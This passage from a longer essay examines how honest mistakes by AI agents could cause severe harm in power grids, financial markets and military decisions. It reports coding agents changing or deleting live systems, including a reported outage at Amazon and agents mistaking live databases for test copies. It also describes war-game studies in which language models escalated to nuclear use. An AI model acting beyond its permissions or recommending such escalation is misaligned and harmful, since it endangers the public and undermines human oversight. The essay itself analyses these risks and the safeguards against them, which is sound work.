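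Older kinds of machine learning work more directly with grid equipment than language models do. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. These programs are built for narrow tasks, so evidence about them doesn't apply to a language model that chooses its own steps.

| Setting | What the AI system does | Who or what acts |
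|---|---|---|
| Grid control room | Explains alarms and suggests basic actions | A human operator |
| Grid planning | Runs simulations and drafts reports | An engineer, after review |
| Local controllers in power, water and other plants | Detects anomalies and balances loads with small predictive models | The controller, within set limits |
| Cloud services | Changes or deletes live systems | The agent, if its permissions allow |

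Cloud services are the exception because their equipment is software, so a coding agent needs only a credential to change it. Such a change can cause an outage, as reportedly happened with Kiro at Amazon. Telecoms networks are also largely controlled by software, and phone companies have long used algorithms to tune them, though those algorithms too are mostly narrow programs.

AI's role in infrastructure may shift from advice toward control. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck*, an industry article about a remotely operated oil and gas project in the North Sea, argues that human operators should still keep final authority. It notes that answers that vary slightly each time may be fine in a draft report but are a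 risk in a process plant. Rabanser and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in agents.

### Tests on grid work

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents on grid engineering, so far in simulation and on stored data. *GridMind* (2025) connected several models to established solvers, the programs engineers use to calculate how power flows. The agents worked on standard test grids with between 14 and 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Solution quality varied little between models, and smaller models did about as well as larger ones, because the solvers did the arithmetic.

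This is a good design, but it protects against only one kind of mistake. A solver that receives the wrong rating for a line will calculate a precise answer that doesn't apply to the real grid. The test grids were also small, whereas EPRI wants Raphson to handle models with 150,000 buses.

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that require them to find evidence in varied power-system records and reason from it in several dependent steps. The best model scored only 74.2% on the benchmark's measure of joint accuracy. Models went wrong at different stages, including finding the evidence, using tools, reasoning and submitting the answer. An agent that fails to find the relevant record when operating a grid could overload a line.

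*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) set agents a task closer to an operator's job. They had to inspect a simulated grid, work out which combinations of failures would be most dangerous, propose permitted remedies and submit a report with evidence. Each agent had a limited budget for checking its proposals. A hidden program then recalculated the physics, so an agent couldn't earn credit for a remedy that didn't work, however confident its report. Agents differed in whether they found the worst failures. They also differed in how they used the checking budget and whether they backed up their claims, which marking only the final answer would not have shown.

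None of these three tests measures the rate of harmful commands on a live grid, which is the *p* an electricity company would need. They also test only one agent at a time. RAND's researchers simulated a grid with many operators and found that overall performance began to decline as more of them had AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, which operators without it struggled to interpret and respond to. This was only a simulation, but it suggests that an agent could pass every test when tested alone and still make its neighbours' mistakes more likely.

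### Official guidance

Security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published the main official advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. It covers the computers that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as power stations, water treatment works and dams. It places predictive machine learning mainly in the layers that run the plant, and language models mainly in the business network, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

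CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. Their other advice includes:

- Limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Send data out of the plant's network to the AI system, without giving the system lasting access back in.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.
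- Train staff to check the AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and to keep their manual skills.

The advice about separate evidence would have helped in 2003, when operators could not rely on the control room's screens, but all the guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners also note that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

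In May 2026, agencies from five of the same countries published advice specifically on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. It also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, and that an uncertain agent stop and pass the problem to a person. The agencies also recommend STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis.

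One of the agencies' weaker suggestions is to have redundant agents check each other's outputs, which gives little protection if the agents share a model or a faulty database. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities", so some operators are evidently not confining agents to low-risk tasks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy.

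### How large a mistake could become

If an agent controlled a power grid and ordered something dangerous, protective relays would limit the damage. Each relay measures current and voltage directly, so errors in the agent's records don't affect it. A relay might not save a worn line that fails below its rated current, but it would disconnect healthy lines before they burned out. Relays helped spread the 2003 blackout, but they also kept most of the equipment intact, which is a large part of why the blackout ended in days.

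Operators can restart a grid that has shut down completely, which engineers call a black start. They begin with power stations that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric plants, or with power from a neighbouring country. They reconnect lines and customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand balanced, and then join the blocks. After the 2025 Iberian collapse, this took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the last of nearly 60 million people got their power back after about 17 hours. After the 2003 blackout in North America, parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

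Even short blackouts can kill people. The public-health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Cold or heat makes an outage much more dangerous. In February 2021 the Texas grid operator cut off millions of customers during a severe freeze to prevent a total collapse of the grid, and many had no power for days. State officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, though the power cuts did not cause all of them.

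For one mistake to kill many thousands of people, the outage would probably have to last for weeks, long after hospitals ran out of generator fuel and water companies could no longer pump. Several failures would have to happen together. Relays would have to fail to stop the fault from destroying large transformers, which can take years to replace. The damage would also have to spread too far for neighbouring regions to help, and the restart would have to fail. A single wrong switching command doesn't cause all these failures, which supports Google DeepMind's view that severe harm from mistakes is unlikely.

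A fault that shuts down a system can also delay its repair. In July 2022, staff at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers removed a filter from the settings of some routers, and the resulting flood of data crashed the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service, and some could not reach emergency services. The engineers needed the same network to access the routers, which delayed the repair. A grid that used one agent, or copies of one model, for both normal operation and restart could have a similar weakness.

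Wrong relay settings are probably the most worrying way an AI agent's advice could lead to a very large accident. EPRI's slides describe an example agent for protection studies whose jobs include updating these settings. Although this is desk work that an engineer reviews, the agent could make the same error in the settings for hundreds of relays, and the engineer could approve them in a batch. Nothing would happen until a storm caused faults in many places. Then the relays would disconnect healthy lines and spread the blackout, or fail to disconnect faulty ones and let the equipment burn. Even if the agent had no access to the live controls, someone would still have to check the settings by a separate method before installing them, and install them in stages so that one error could not reach the whole grid.

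## Financial markets

Trading programs have long sent orders to exchanges without a person's approval, a kind of freedom that language models still lack in grid control rooms. Some of the trading programs' mistakes have been very large. The two best-documented cases happened before language models could trade.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through an error in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in an order against the company, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

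1. The program still contained code for Power Peg, a feature that the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told this code when an order was complete, and they didn't test the old code again.
2. In late July 2012 the company installed new code on the program's eight servers, reusing the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
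3. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the old code kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.
4. In about 45 minutes the program made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The company hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Technicians then tried to fix the program while it was still trading by removing the new code from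 the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The company had a smaller accident ten months earlier. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. (Coding agents have made a similar mistake by taking a live database for a test copy.) The company corrected that system but did not broadly review its other protections against wrong orders.

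An American rule already required brokers to have automatic controls against such orders. Knight Capital, a large, regulated company, had left out a required control, and its own compliance review had found nothing wrong. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect mistakes to cause little severe harm as long as people keep applying the usual precautions, a condition that Knight did not meet.

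### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which staff at the SEC wrote jointly with staff at the American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The main share indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes.

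The report traces the fall to a large investor that used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time" (report quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). The same investor had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of similar size, but this one took about 20 minutes.

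The rising volume that afternoon made the program sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of this trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold a position for seconds or minutes, passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

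At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many individual shares traded at prices as low as a cent and as high as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

People still dispute the cause. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the E-Mini trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. They could still have made it worse, because a strategy that does no harm in a calm market can add to the selling in a falling one. The exchange's operator objected that the large investor's orders were only a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 American prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating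 the market, though it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash.

The selling program probably wasn't enough on its own to cause the price drop. It had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the price hit bottom, and it sold the rest while the price was rising.

### What an agent would change

Both programs followed fixed rules, so the mistaken beliefs belonged to the people who built and used them. A capable AI agent might have avoided both accidents. It could have read the 97 emails, or noticed that 212 orders shouldn't produce millions of trades.

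AI agents need independent limits too, because they can also trade much faster than people can investigate. An agent told to sell quickly without disturbing the market might also mistake heavy volume for evidence of willing buyers.

An agent's mistakes could be harder to catch than Knight Capital's. Knight's program kept sending duplicate orders, which a simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have revealed. An agent that misread a company's accounts might send ordinary-looking orders, each within its limits and with a sensible explanation.

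### How one wrong trade spreads

Most mistaken trades harm only the firm that makes them. A mistake endangers others when it moves a price they have to respond to.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and has borrowed $400 million, so it holds $500 million of bonds. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 20% of its holdings. If a mistaken sale elsewhere lowers the price of the bonds by 4%, the fund's holdings are worth $480 million and its own money shrinks to $80 million, less than 17% of the total. To get back to 20%, it has to sell $80 million of bonds, four times what it lost. Those sales lower the price again, and other funds have to sell too.

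If each fall of 1% forces sales that cause a further fall of *x*%, an initial fall of *d* grows to

*d* + *xd* + *x*²*d* + … = *d*/(1 − *x*).

With *x* at 0.45, a fall of 1% becomes 1.8%. If twice as many funds follow the same rule, *x* might double to 0.9, and the same mistake would produce a fall of 10%. If *x* is 1 or more, the fall continues until someone who doesn't depend on borrowed money decides to buy. A firm can't calculate *x* from its own books, because the value depends on what everyone else holds.

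Firms that react alike also make the initial fall larger. Suppose 100 agents misread the same announcement and each wrongly trades $10 million. If each is as likely to buy as to sell, most of the trades cancel out, and the net imbalance is typically about $100 million. If they all misread it the same way, as copies of one model might, the imbalance is $1 billion.

This can happen without AI. In autumn 2022, British pension funds with similar borrowed positions had to sell government bonds as prices fell, and the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The market absorbed the selling this time.

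### The existing brakes

After 2010, American regulators strengthened the safeguards that can stop a fast-moving error.

| Brake | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Pauses trading after a sharp move. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 in one day stops US share trading for 15 minutes | Slow losses, and markets where firms trade directly with each other |
| Position limit | Blocks orders that would take a firm's holdings above a set size | Many firms making the same mistake within their limits |
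| Kill switch | Disconnects a firm or program from the market | The positions it has already built up |
| Cancelled trade | Reverses trades at clearly wrong prices | Wrong trades at plausible prices |

Knight Capital's case shows that cancelling trades is a weak remedy for mistakes. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and the company had to take the loss on the rest.

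These brakes also don't cover bank runs, because a customer who moves a deposit isn't trading on an exchange. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning. Regulators closed the bank that morning. Companies might have agents move spare cash between banks. If many of these agents believed the same false report about a bank, they could start a run within minutes, and the withdrawals could ruin a bank that had been sound. Deposit insurance would calm some customers, but companies often hold far more than the insured amount. A central bank could help with emergency loans if it acted in time.

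Bad lending develops too slowly to trigger any of these brakes. An agent that overestimates what borrowers can repay could approve loans for a year before many of them default. The Bank of England's committee lists weak lending standards among the problems highlighted by recent failures, including that of the mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions in February 2026, but it doesn't attribute those failures to AI. If lending agents at many firms made this error for long enough, Google DeepMind's scheme would probably class the result as a structural risk, since people would have had time to notice. To notice the error in that time, though, they would have to check the loans before borrowers stopped paying.

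### What officials expect

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) identified four sources of danger: the AI that banks and insurers use, AI in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee reviewed the evidence again in March 2026 and found little sign that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions in lending, insurance or trading. An important reason was that firms considered such systems too opaque and unpredictable. The committee warned that adoption could accelerate as the technology improved, and that a firm might deploy agents that were profitable for it but made markets more prone to sharp movements.

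Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, similarly said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that shoppers' agents mostly made recommendations and left the payment to a person. But technology and payment companies were working to automate payment too. She thought it unrealistic to have a person approve every action by an agent, and asked whether markets would need new circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. The International Monetary Fund had already recommended in 2024 that authorities review their trading halts with AI in mind.

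The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in its final guidance in October 2026 that highly autonomous agents could take "unauthorized or erroneous actions" and disrupt connected systems (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). It said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person (CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). It also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals unexpectedly. The guidance is sensible, but the FSB can't compel anyone to follow it.

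In November, the Bank's committee examined what could happen if agents at different firms respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Regulators may also need authority over the companies that supply the models, since many firms could depend on one supplier. Britain has legal powers for this, but in April the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that they were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

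### Experiments with language-model traders

Few experiments have tested herding, so officials' worries about it rest mostly on reasoning. *LLM Trading*, by Henning, Ojha and colleagues, tested language models in a classic laboratory market where people tend to create bubbles and crashes. Traders buy and sell an asset whose true value they can work out. In some markets every trader was a copy of one model, and in others different models competed. The models generally kept the price near the true value and produced only weak bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's do.

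This result is reassuring only where the models have the right information. Traders who all calculate the correct value will keep a market stable, but if their figures are wrong, less variety among them means fewer will take the other side of a mistaken trade.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade*, Lopez Lira had language models trade in a simulated stock market using different strategies, such as buying shares that look cheap or following recent price movements. The models kept to their strategies, and the market showed both realistic pricing and bubbles. This consistency makes agents more predictable for an operator, but an agent can do exactly what its user asked and still contribute to a crash, as the program that sold E-Minis in 2010 did.

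How investors learn seems to matter too. In simulated withdrawals from an investment fund, simple trial-and-error learners pulled out too often when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Language models analysed the situation better but made different predictions about what the others would do, so their behaviour was harder to predict.

None of these simulations shows how often agents would make the same costly mistake in a real market. *Project Logos* (2026) may give better evidence on herding. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers that use language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike.

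### How large the losses could become

A single agent's trading mistake could probably bankrupt its owner, but the wider market should recover. Knight Capital raised $400 million from investors within days of its failure and merged with a competitor the following year. Other traders gained part of what it lost, and the failure damaged no factories or power lines. A person who sold shares at the bottom of the flash crash may not have recovered the money, but the companies themselves were worth much the same the next day.

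A mistake could do far more damage in a financial system that was already weak. The Bank of England's committee warned in March 2026 that several existing weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time. If many agents mistakenly sold at once in those conditions, they could force indebted funds to sell too, and losses could spread to banks. Central banks can stop much of this by lending or buying bonds if they recognise the problem quickly.

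Central banks can't make bad loans good, so a shared lending error is the more worrying case. The financial crisis that began in 2007 followed years of bad mortgage lending. It eliminated almost nine million jobs in the United States, and employment took years to recover. Lending agents that all made the same error could contribute to a crisis of that size, but only if banks, auditors and regulators all overlooked the bad loans for a long time. Even a crisis that large would probably not meet Google DeepMind's threshold for severe harm.

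## Military decisions

War is one of the two settings where Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think an AI system's mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. Their simplest remedy when the stakes are extreme is not to use AI at all, but competition makes that hard in war. A government may fear that if it keeps AI out of its air defences, it will lose to one that doesn't. It may even deploy a system it knows to be unreliable because a rival might do so first.

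War also weakens the argument that defences against adversaries will stop mistakes too. An electricity company can block any command that would burn out a power line, because it never wants to burn one out. An army does sometimes want to launch its missiles, so a safeguard has to check whether the target is the right one, which the agent may have misjudged. There may be only seconds to check, while the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. A country that suffers a mistaken attack may also strike back deliberately.

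### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery (a ground-based unit that shoots down missiles) shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The table traces the decision, using findings from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

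| Stage | What happened | Wrong belief | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The radar tracked the Tornado, which did not answer an electronic request to identify itself | The aircrew thought their identification equipment worked | The aircrew, if the cockpit had warned them of the fault |
| Classification | The descending Tornado fitted the computer's very broad description of an anti-radiation missile | The aircraft was a missile | Planners, by narrowing the description to the known Iraqi threat |
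| Recommendation | A symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery | The battery was under attack | Other units with a wider view of the airspace |
| Action | The crew fired in self-defence | The same | The crew, by waiting |

The crew followed their rules, so this was an honest mistake by people and software together. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

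Two of the missing checks may have had the same cause. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider airspace. The inquiry thought the lack of this equipment might also explain why the battery didn't have the codes for a second identification signal, which all the coalition's aircraft used.

The following month, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement must have looked like confirmation.

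The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance. The batteries had engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a coalition aircraft.

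Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a very low error rate, about one in 20,000. But only nine real missiles were engaged, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When real threats are rare, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms can be false.

Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition "ruled the skies", so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. Anyone who knew how the war was going could have taken this into account, but the battery's computer classified the Tornado only by its flight profile and its failure to answer identification signals.

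The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic design like Patriot's. An operator who takes an extra minute might spare a friendly aircraft or let a real missile through, and the right balance depends on which is more likely to be approaching.

Better technology has not eliminated friendly fire. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet fighter jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

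### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

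Petrov knew things the software did not take into account. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, although they could have detected missiles only later in their flight. None of this proved the alarm was false, and Petrov later said he had been far from certain.

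His scepticism can be expressed in numbers. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 100. Even if the system never misses an attack, about 99% of its alarms will be false. An officer who looks only at the system's confidence will overlook this, because the share of false alarms depends on how rare nuclear attacks are.

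Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He had no authority to launch anything. A report of an attack would have gone to senior commanders and then to the Soviet leadership, who might have waited for radar confirmation or doubted the warning for the same reasons he did. But they would have had very little time, and relations with Washington were already dangerous. Earlier that month, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

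Petrov's story is a weaker argument for human control than it first appears, because the Patriot battery had human operators too. Petrov had more time than they did, understood the weaknesses of his equipment and had good reason to doubt the warning, since a first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles. A language model could easily know this as well, but it would be harder for it to give that knowledge enough weight against an apparently reliable sensor, and to recognise when to leave the decision to someone else.

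### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study of how language models behave in simulated crises, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and did not tell them that the countries were simulated.

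All five models escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the details of the prompts probably affected the results. Every model they tested is now obsolete.

A later study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they meant to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

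At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for use on the battlefield) in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action (anything from an alert to an attack), the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

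The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model could tell it was an accident. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini made one of them deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. GPT-5.2 had described its plan in one of those cases as a "controlled" response, limited to military targets.

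There are good reasons not to treat these games as a forecast. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so escalation was often a sensible way to play. One of the two leaders was described in his profile as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. In some scenarios, the attacker was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly, that the scenarios were artificial, and that newer models may behave differently.

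In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models on single multiple-choice decisions instead of a long game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied which real country the model was advising, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

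In the 76 scenarios about escalation, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often (8% of the time) and Zhipu's GLM most often (23%). Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actually using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. The benchmark has no correct answers, so these percentages are not error rates.

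The answers were also unstable. When a model was asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, it gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Someone who asks only once would not see this variation. For example, if a model recommended a nuclear threat on one run in five, and five officers each asked it separately, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them would get that recommendation.

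### Mistake, goal or role-play

A model that chooses a nuclear strike in a game usually understands what the strike does, so the choice counts as an honest mistake here only if the model is wrong about some important fact. The clearest mistakes in Payne's games were wrong predictions. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted that none would come.

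Models' willingness to escalate often changes with details that have nothing to do with a goal, which suggests that it doesn't come from a fixed one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a single decision in the last round of a conflict between two invented countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and the other side could not retaliate. The study varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

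Role-play explains part of the behaviour. In the Japanese-language study, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but made a choice when the same decision came up as a move in a game. The assigned roles can't be the whole explanation, though, because Payne's three models played the same leaders in very different ways, and each largely kept its own style when it changed sides.

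The models probably have tendencies that the framing of a question can easily strengthen or weaken. This sensitivity to framing is evidence against a settled desire for war, but it can still cause mistakes. A staff officer who describes a crisis as a threat to the nation's survival may get a more aggressive recommendation without knowing that the wording caused it. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences that raised such a threat and mentioned a nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often.

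None of these studies tested Petrov's problem directly. Jensen and colleagues asked models how far to escalate and gave them five options, none of which was to check whether the reported facts were true. A model could do well on such a test and still give terrible advice after a false alarm.

### AI in targeting

Armed forces already use AI to help find targets. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme of this kind, analyses drone images and video to identify possible targets. In 2024, a senior technology official at US Central Command said that such tools had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people had checked the results.

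The most detailed public allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers as saying that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that an officer sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to verify targets independently. If the officers' figures were right, the system wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people, and 20 seconds would have been too little time to find most of the errors.

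Investigations of earlier mistaken strikes show how much damage wrong information can do even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had the wrong location for it. Reviewers checked the target against databases of protected sites, but those databases listed the embassy at its old address. China has never fully accepted that the bombing was an accident.

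In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist carrying a bomb. The Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike, called it an "honest mistake" and blamed a combination of errors, including poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

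In February 2026 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed well over a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry held the United States responsible and blamed outdated information about the site, which had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. An AI system was not among the reported causes.

AI could make this kind of mistake rarer or more common. A system that compared every target with recent satellite images might detect a playground where the database lists a barracks. But a system that drew up hundreds of targets a day from the same old database would reproduce its errors faster than people could check them.

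American policy allows either outcome. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops and fields them, but the directive exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles from sudden attack. That description fits Patriot fairly well.

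Developers can refuse to take part, but they can face consequences for it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it considered them too unreliable. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Shah and colleagues had this kind of pressure in mind, although here it came from a customer as well as from rival countries.

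### Human control of nuclear weapons

Most of these mistakes, however terrible, are far below Google DeepMind's bar for severe harm, but one that led to nuclear war would far exceed it. Governments have been more willing to promise restraint in using AI for nuclear decisions than for other decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and created no means of checking compliance.

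By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made some form of this commitment. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to become more involved in selecting targets, judging how far a crisis has escalated and communicating with the other side.

The promises mostly concern the final decision, but a mistake can enter much earlier. In 1983 humans already controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and the danger came from a false warning. A president with ten minutes to decide couldn't examine the satellite data. If an AI system had combined the data into a confident but mistaken summary, the president could have full control of the weapons and still order a launch in response to an attack that wasn't happening.

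American policy partly reflects this. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. Whether that person could catch a false warning would depend on what else they could see. An officer with only the AI system's summary is in much the same position as the Patriot crew. An officer who can also check a separate radar and knows how often the system has been wrong has a better chance of recognising a false alarm, as Petrov did.

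## When an agent should defer in a situation without precedent

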